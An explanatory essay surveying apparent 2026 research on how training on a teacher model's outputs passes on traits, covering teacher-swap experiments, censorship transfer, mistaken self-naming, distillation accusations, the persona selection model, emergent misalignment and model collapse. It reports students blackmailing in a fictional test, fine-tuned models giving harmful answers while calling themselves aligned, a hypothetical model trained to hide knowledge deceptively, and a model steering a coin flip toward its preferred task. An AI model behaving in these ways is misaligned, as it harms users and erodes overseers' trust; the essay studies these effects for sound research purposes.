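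Negative emotion fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, whichever model wrote the answers. Gemini's own SFT data may contain prompts that draw out frustrated answers, or may fail to teach the model how to respond to repeated criticism. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

A model can't blackmail anyone unless it notices the opportunity. Olmo 3 almost never noticed it after SFT, so its low blackmail rate may only reflect limited ability. Gemini 3 Flash is a better test. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

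### Replacing answers works better than deleting them

The team then mixed the two sets by replacing Olmo's answers with Gemini's at random. Date confusion rose roughly in line with Gemini's share of the data. Blackmail rose faster and less evenly, so a fairly small share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it.

They also tried replacing or deleting chosen groups of answers. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. These were the results for date confusion:

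| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo's | No |

The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. In both cases, the team could turn a behavior on or off by changing the source of the answers in about 5% to 7% of the data, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

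Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts may work better than deleting the prompts because it gives the student examples of a better response. Suppose the student would question a 2026 date 20% of the time from pretraining alone, and training on Gemini's other answers raises this to 40% because doubting the date fits their general manner. Deleting the date prompts leaves the rate at 40%. Replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's gives the student 734 examples of a model that mostly accepts the date and gets on with the task, which could bring the rate close to zero.

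These percentages are invented, but the team's interpretation is similar. They think date confusion comes mainly from the date prompts but fits Gemini's other answers well enough to return without those prompts. For blackmail, they suspect that Gemini's answers teach the student to play roles, and that it then plays the role it is given in the fictional test.

The role-play explanation is less secure, because almost every group of answers the team replaced had some effect on blackmail. In one case, they used Gemini's answers only for 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused. Blackmail increased even though these prompts made up less than 1% of the data.

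### Why subliminal learning is an unlikely cause

Subliminal learning usually depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and Kimi and GLM come from other companies. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers. They showed less date confusion but more blackmail than their teachers, and the choice of teacher hardly affected how much negative emotion they showed.

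That uneven pattern also counts against the simple version of another theory, that the student recognises the answers as Gemini's and takes on everything it associates with Gemini. It is still possible that the student infers what kind of assistant would have written all of the answers. The data may also contain mild signs of each habit that the filters miss. That would resemble phantom transfer, which also works between different base models. These results are preliminary and come from one student model, and the team still doesn't know which examples carry the habits.

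The practical difficulty for developers is that replacement requires a teacher without the habit. Google DeepMind points out that developers can also benefit from this transfer, because once they have given one model a good habit, for example through reinforcement learning, they can pass it to later models through their training answers.

### A censored teacher whose student was not censored

A month later, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result with a different pair of models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, they trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The student improved at finance and did not become censored.

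The researchers work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, examines the inner workings of AI models for high-risk uses. CTGT also markets to the finance industry, and the study compares CTGT's own finance models favourably with competitors', so the company has a commercial reason to show that a bank can safely use a model with a Chinese teacher. But it published the test questions, the scoring code and the weights of a smaller finance model, so others can check part of the work.

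The test has 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair, for example, covers the Tiananmen and Gwangju crackdowns. The pairing distinguishes a model that avoids grim subjects in general from one that avoids them only when they involve China. When asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek cited bad weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll. For the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a figure of three to five million dead. The student model named collectivisation and inflated grain quotas as causes of the Chinese famine.

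Four judge models from four American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap is the score on the China question minus the score on its match. For the 76 political pairs, the averages were:

| Model | China questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no extra training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
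| Trained on its own answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student's gap fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. If the student had picked up even a tenth of the teacher's gap, its own gap would have risen by about 4.5 points.

The other 76 pairs cover politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02, and the gaps of the three GPT-OSS models were between 2.6 and 3.9. This implies that those three had a gap of roughly 6 to 7 points on the economic pairs alone. The untouched American model shows this gap even though it had no Chinese teacher, so the economic questions are probably less well matched than the political ones.

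For the third row of the table, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B hints about its own mistakes and trained it on its corrected work. In every repeat of the experiment, it did as well on financial reasoning as the model trained on DeepSeek's answers. That model may therefore have learned very little that was specific to DeepSeek, in which case it had little opportunity to pick up DeepSeek's censorship.

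Narrow training data could explain most of the difference from Google DeepMind's results. The Olmo prompts were a broad sample of what people ask an assistant, and 7% of them involved dates, the subject of one of the habits. A set of financial reasoning problems probably contains few or no examples of how DeepSeek answers questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan. The students also had different starting points. GPT-OSS-120B was already an assistant with an established way of answering political questions, whereas the Gemini student was a base model that had to learn how to be an assistant from the 10,000 answers.

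A better test for general assistants would be to train a base model on DeepSeek's answers to a broad set of questions, with the answers about China removed. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that some of the censorship might still appear in the trained model. Until someone runs that test, CTGT's result is reassuring mainly for developers who want to teach a model one narrow skill from a censored teacher.

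### Models that give another model's name

Google DeepMind and CTGT knew which model had generated their training data. Outsiders usually don't know this about a released model, so they look for clues in its answers. A popular clue is an answer in which the model gives another model's name as its own.

*Who do LLMs self-identify as* describes a 2026 survey of 190 models. Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages. The survey left out services that add a hidden system prompt, since the prompt could supply a name. Wrong names made up about 8% of all answers, and a small number of models gave most of them. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

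When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. This pattern could come from training on Claude's answers, but Claude models have made similar mistakes. One called itself Qwen in Chinese, and another called itself DeepSeek-V3 in Russian. ZenMux's *Data Explorer* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly in all of its English answers but in only 67.3% of its simplified Chinese answers. Chinese web text about AI assistants often mentions DeepSeek and Qwen, which is a simpler explanation for Claude's mistakes than secret training on those models' answers.

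The rates also depend heavily on the questions and the date. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, counted names in the models' written reasoning as well as in their answers, and found another model's name in 77% of responses from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% from Kimi K2.5. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers on July 17, 2026. Three days later it did so in none of 40, probably because Moonshot changed something on its servers. A developer can evidently remove this clue without changing the source of the training data.

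### A controlled test of mistaken names

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* tests whether training on a teacher's answers can pass on the teacher's name even when the answers never mention it. The experimenters collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions from the human-written No Robots dataset, deleted every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, and trained other models on the rest.

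Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 called itself a GPT model in 25.6% of answers to questions about its identity. That share rose to 45.5% after training on the original human-written answers, or to 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers instead. Claude Sonnet 4's answers had a larger effect. After training on them, the model named Claude in 52.8% of its answers, compared with 2.8% after training on the human-written ones.

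The likely cause is pretraining text. Olmo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and includes examples of Claude's writing. A student that learns to write like Claude may therefore also call itself Claude, because that name usually appears with that style. Consistent with this, answers from the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect, perhaps because its style is less like the ChatGPT text on the web. Students also tended to name older, better-known models than the one that had taught them.

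To separate style from content, the experimenters had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English with no formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the increase in uses of Claude's name shrank from 66 points to 28, so some of the effect came from content. The experiment used only 22 identity questions and one training run for each condition, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

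These results make a model's mistaken name weaker evidence of unauthorised copying. When Olmo's Instruct models get their name wrong, they consistently say they are ChatGPT, and the public training data for Olmo 3 Instruct confirms that OpenAI models wrote many of the answers. But the base model already called itself GPT in a quarter of its answers, and training on human-written answers raised that figure further. So even when the teacher is known, the name alone doesn't show how much of the confusion came from the teacher.

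A borrowed name is also weak evidence of how a model behaves otherwise. One large Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude 40.3% of the time but kept its old positions on China. In all five answers on Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 called its status contested. This is CTGT's result in reverse, with a censored student and an uncensored teacher. As in CTGT's case, the training questions were unlikely to cover the subject.

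Kimi K3 shows a similar separation between the name a model goes by and the way it writes. In tests from *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, and Kimi did so in 11%. A system prompt telling Kimi that it was Claude didn't change this. But the same prompt raised the Chinese model GLM 5.2's share of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese subjects from 17% to 85%. Telling GLM instead that a Western company had developed it raised the share to between 62% and 81%, so most of the change wasn't specific to Claude.

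The same post describes tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which Kimi K3 produced exact version codes for Claude models, including release dates. Such specific details are harder to explain by general familiarity with a famous name. The real Claude models never gave these codes when describing themselves, so Kimi can't have learned them by imitating those descriptions. The codes could have come from stored records of requests to Claude, which would suggest deliberate collection, or from public software that contains them.

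### What the companies' own records can show

American AI companies base their accusations on different evidence, mainly records of who used their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked the February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

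One of the requests used persona conditioning by telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. Other requests linked to DeepSeek asked Claude to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If DeepSeek trained a model on those replies, the student would have learned censorship from a teacher that isn't normally censored in this way. What a student learns therefore depends on the developer's instructions to the teacher as well as the teacher's usual behaviour.

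OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to a US House committee. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also reported that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. In testimony for an April hearing, the policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood said Google and xAI had made such accusations too.

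The alleged scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, Lawfare reported. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, and had accused seven Chinese companies in all. The periods overlap, so the two Alibaba figures shouldn't be added. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the September figures, mentions one distillation case that involved its most advanced model classes, Fable and Mythos.

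If these records are accurate, they are good evidence that people connected to the companies collected the outputs, but weaker evidence about training. Some requests linked to DeepSeek were for Claude to grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning but doesn't produce text for a student to imitate. A company may also collect answers and discard most of them. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to the number of training examples, and an even poorer one to how much the student improved. Outsiders can't check the account records, and the companies making the accusations compete with the ones they accuse.

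The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how uncertain it can be which model's outputs were used to train another. A week after Kimi K3's release in July, the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop it (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). OpenAI's president thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the American claims about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries (summarised in CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson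 Answers Reporter’s Question*).

Outsiders could get somewhat better evidence by comparing a model with an earlier version from the same developer. If the new version assigns much more probability than the old one to Claude's answers, but not to answers from other possible teachers, Claude's text probably entered its training between the two versions. This wouldn't show whether the developer collected the text through fraudulent accounts or found it on the web.

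## Theories of why these datasets shape behaviour

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models on warm answers made them less accurate. Google DeepMind removed the answers that showed a habit from the training data, but the trained model still had the habit. The SFT loss alone explains neither result. Minimizing it makes the dataset's answers more probable after the dataset's questions, but many different student models could fit the same data equally well and behave differently on other inputs. A theory has to explain why training produces one of these models rather than another.

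### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model needs some representation of the speaker to predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument. Pretraining therefore teaches it a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and science-fiction AIs. When a developer lays out text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model simulates the assistant as one more character, which later training refines.

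Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who don't claim the idea as their own, describe the effect of fine-tuning in terms of probability. Before fine-tuning, the model has a distribution over possible assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example gives more weight to the assistants likely to have written that answer and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so a system prompt or a long conversation can shift it again.

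Suppose the assistant can only be a supportive friend or a careful adviser, and the model starts with a 20% probability that the assistant is the friend. The friend writes a warm answer 90% of the time and the adviser 30% of the time, so each warm training answer multiplies the odds in favour of the friend by 3. The friend also lets a user's false claim pass 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the adviser, but the training answers never show this difference.

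| Warm answers in training | Probability of the friend | Chance of letting a false claim pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 29% |
| 3 | 87% | 35% |

The last column is a weighted average over the two characters. After three answers, it is 0.87 × 40% + 0.13 × 5%, or about 35%. The chance of letting a false claim pass has nearly tripled, even though none of the training answers responded to a false claim.

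If the training prompts had told the assistant to be warm, both characters would have written warm answers nearly every time, so those answers would hardly have changed the odds between them. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way. The example also suggests why training on warm but honest disagreement, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose, might work. A third character, such as a kind doctor who is blunt about facts, would fit those answers better than either the friend or the adviser.

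The arithmetic is only an illustration, because at this rate a few dozen of the 3,667 warm answers would have made the friend a near certainty, whereas the real models grew warmer over two full passes through the data. Marks and colleagues also consider the literal version, in which fine-tuning only conditions the base model's predictions on new evidence, and call it somewhat too strong.

### Results that fit the persona account

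Some of the best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of American states as 38. In another, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

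Other evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature, or recurring pattern, in GPT-4o's hidden states that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

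Vetter and colleagues concluded that training text with a relevant meaning isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of a language model, matters too. This finding is a slight problem for the persona account, because a nasty remark should be evidence of a nasty character whoever phrased it. The account could still hold if a human's forum post is evidence about forum users, and only text that looks like an assistant's answer is evidence about the assistant.

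### How complete is it?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result of a coin flip that would decide between them. The model gave the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference across similar tests. A model that was only simulating the user should have no reason to favour the assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into other characters, but they also take seriously the possibility that the model has acquired preferences of its own.

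A model could deceive users without playing a dishonest character. Suppose a developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, a character who knows the results and lies about it. Or it could switch to Bob, a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. Bob is honest, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception in the second case.

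Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the longer post, cautions that models with longer and more intensive post-training may become less like any character from pretraining. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* makes this its main objection. It accepts the account as roughly true of current models, but argues that pretraining text contains no real examples of an AI far more intelligent than people, so reinforcement learning that produced one would have to take the character beyond anything in that text. This is less of a problem for instruction datasets, because a knowledgeable person could have written most of the answers.

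Another criticism is that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. In the comments on a forum copy of *the persona selection model*, one reader pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The reader argued that if models trained on insecure code had remained well behaved, supporters would have counted that as a success too. The reply was that the code in the experiment looks worse than ordinary carelessness, and that the account predicts only that malicious behaviour will increase relative to the model's starting point.

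A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose 0.1% of candidate assistants are malicious and 10% are careless. The malicious ones put a flaw in 90% of their code, the careless ones in 30% and the rest in 1%. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is only about 2%, and carelessness is far more likely. After five flawed answers, the probability of malice is about 71%, because a careless programmer would probably have got something right by then. The prediction therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured in the pretraining data. Forecasts made before an experiment would be much better evidence than explanations made afterwards.

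### Characters that don't hold together

If harmful training selects a malicious character, the model should choose a description of such a character as the one that fits it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, using six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each trained on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 other questions and counted the questions on which at least one answer was harmful.

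| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models behaved badly but described themselves as aligned. The persona account could explain this if a malicious character would lie about itself, but then the finance model should have lied too. Weckauff and colleagues note that the account also doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be. Their early analysis of hidden states suggests that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-description almost independently, so training could change one without the other.

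Training on harmful data may damage a model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as changing which one it plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way became worse at playing different people. When answering questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when asked again. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of different characters also varied along fewer dimensions.

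### Ordinary generalisation

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that models learn habits from examples and extend them to similar situations, and that some of the examples are too mild for anyone to notice. Google DeepMind lists this as one of its hypotheses for why filtering fails.

Suppose a dataset has 200 answers that plainly flatter the user and 1,000 that do so slightly. If each plain example has one unit of effect and each slight one has a tenth of a unit, the total effect is 200 + 100 = 300 units. A filter that catches 95% of the plain examples and 10% of the slight ones leaves 10 plain and 900 slight, for an effect of 10 + 90 = 100 units. The developer sees that nearly all the obvious flattery has gone, but a third of the effect remains.

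Training a model on one habit can also strengthen another if both depend on some of the same weights. For example, if apologetic people in pretraining text also tend to back down, a model may use some of the same weights for both behaviours. Training that strengthens the apologies then also makes backing down more likely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls this the accumulation account and tests it against an inference account, in which the data are evidence about their author.

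The two theories predict different effects from spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over more subjects. Spreading should dilute the harm if it is a by-product of learning each subject, but should make it worse if the data are evidence about an author. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just be ignorant of medicine, while someone who is also wrong about money, sport and code looks reckless. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, spreading the same amount of data over four subjects made broad misalignment worse.

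Evidence for the inference account also comes from directions in the model's hidden states that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one and that existed before the harmful training. Removing these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning the data at all.

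Other results from the same model fit the inference account less well. The first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, even though harmless chat gives little evidence of a malicious author. Models trained on insecure code presented as material for a lesson also gave misaligned answers at least as often as models trained on the same code without that stated purpose. The evidence comes from one model with low rates of misalignment, and it does not clearly favour either account.

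### A regular pattern in how traits spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trait spreads from the subject in the training data to other subjects. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families to give unsafe or sycophantic advice, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. They then converted each rate of bad answers into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. This is the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. On that scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

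Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to 54%. Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much of the trait the model learned.

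Training only some of the layers could change the slope. For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject.

Both theories are consistent with the difference between the two traits. Sycophancy may be a more general feature of character than unsafe medical advice, or agreeing with the user may be much the same behaviour on every subject. But neither theory, as its supporters have stated it, predicts a straight line or a role for particular layers.

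### Underspecification

The student may also fall back on pretraining in situations the training data never covered. Google DeepMind calls this underspecification. It would explain why Qwen kept its positions on Taiwan after training on Claude's everyday answers, and why GPT-OSS-120B didn't pick up DeepSeek's censorship from training on financial reasoning. Both models were already assistants, so they would have fallen back on their earlier fine-tuning as well as on pretraining.

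An extreme version holds that pretraining permanently sets some traits, regardless of the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's experiments rule this out for date confusion and blackmail, because the Gemini student lost both behaviours when it trained on Olmo's answers.

The deletion experiments are a harder test of the ordinary version of the underspecification theory. Once the team deleted the prompts about dates, the dataset should no longer have specified how to treat them, and the same base model should have fallen back on the same behaviour whichever model wrote the remaining answers. Yet it doubted the date when Gemini had written them and not when Olmo had. Underspecification can explain why the training left this behaviour open, but not why the results differed. The remaining answers must have carried some information about how to treat dates, through either the character they suggested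 or mild examples that the filter missed.

The warmth study poses a similar problem. The warm and cold answers came from the same conversations, so they left out the same subjects, but only the warm models became less accurate.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Rewriting the tone | Swapping the teacher | Deleting bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Adds the other traits of people who use that tone, unless the answers contradict them | Changes behaviour even on subjects the answers don't cover | Does little if the remaining answers suggest the same character |
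| Ordinary generalisation | Adds traits the rewrites slightly show, or that usually go with the tone | Changes behaviour most on subjects like those in the answers | Works as far as it also removes the mild examples |
| Underspecification | Changes little on subjects the answers don't cover | Changes little on subjects the answers don't cover | Returns the behaviour to its pretraining level |

Underspecification is fairly easy to distinguish from persona selection and ordinary generalisation. Those two are much harder to tell apart, and Google DeepMind doesn't know which of them explains its deletion results. This is partly because a character is largely a set of habits that go together. A model that represents "supportive friend" may give the same answers as one that has only learned that warmth and agreement tend to occur together.

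Even inoculation prompting doesn't distinguish the persona account from the simpler one. On the persona account, a request for bad code removes the evidence of malice. On the simpler account, the request makes the bad code probable in advance, which leaves the model little to learn. These explanations are nearly equivalent. If every candidate character would almost certainly write a given answer, the answer isn't evidence for one character over another, and its loss is already low.

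Experiments like the one with Pangolin are more promising because the model saw only a description of a German-speaking assistant and had no mild examples of German answers to learn from. A similar test could use documents to describe an invented type of assistant with two unrelated traits, then train the model on answers that show only one of them. If the other trait also appeared, leftover examples couldn't explain it, though the model might have learned the pairing from the documents without representing a character.

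Training on responses rewritten in a warm tone, with every correction kept, would be a less decisive test. It could show that tone alone does harm, but not whether the model had inferred a character or only learned which habits go together.

### Losing variety over many rounds

All these theories concern traits that a student picks up, but training on model output can also remove the variety of the original data. When each new model trains on the previous one's output, this loss can build up until the models are useless, which researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real distribution.

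The simplest case is a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean:

s² = (1/n) Σ (x − x̄)²

The sample mean x̄ is always at least as close to the sample, in mean squared distance, as the true mean is, so s² is slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution that produced the numbers. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

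The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, which is less than the average, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs with large variances pull up the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each round, but the median still falls to about 36% because the random errors remain.

Text has a similar problem with rare ideas. If 1% of a model's answers to a question contain an unusual idea, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of leaving it out (0.99¹⁰⁰). A next model trained only on that sample could not recover the idea. Developers who pick the most probable answer speed up the loss by deliberately excluding rare ones.

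### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve example throws away the old data every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, because in practice new text is added to the old. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. The original stories, which served as the "real" data, were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then wrote a new set of stories to train the next. The error on held-out stories rose round after round when each new set replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the new set was added to all the earlier data.

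The extra volume of data doesn't explain the difference. In another test, the researchers discarded the old stories each round and generated a larger new set to match the size of the growing collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also analysed a series of simple linear models, in which the reason is easier to see. If each round replaces the data, each adds one unit of error, for a total of 100 after 100 rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the collection at round i and adds 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the synthetic sets grow each round but old data are discarded, round i adds 1/i units, and the total reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and grows without limit.

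Avoiding collapse in this sense only means the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the models stopped producing finer details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data performed worse than one trained only on real data.

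### Why one round of imitation is different

Most instruction datasets involve a single round, in which a teacher writes the answers and a student trains on them. In the bell-curve example, one round with 100 examples reduces the variance by 1%, and instruction datasets often have far more examples than that. The student was also pretrained on human text, which works a little like the original data that Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept, although fine-tuning can override some of that pretraining.

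Synthetic data can also add new information, because the teacher may know things the student doesn't, and tests or known solutions can remove wrong answers. The bell-curve example has neither a better teacher nor an outside check, so it is weak evidence about whether a student will gain ability from one round of training.

A single round can still remove a lot of variety if the dataset is narrow from the start. This happens when a teacher gives nearly everyone the same metaphor for time, or when a developer keeps only the answer with the highest reward. More samples would fix the sampling error in the bell-curve example, but not this narrowness. The similarity between today's models is therefore weak evidence of collapse, since a few shared teachers could produce it in one step.

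Rounds of training accumulate if the teacher learned from an earlier model's answers and its student goes on to teach another model. Developers also add human text, new teachers and new checks, so the process is very different from refitting the same curve 100 times. But a developer who generates each dataset with the previous model and discards the older data moves closer to the conditions in which collapse occurs.
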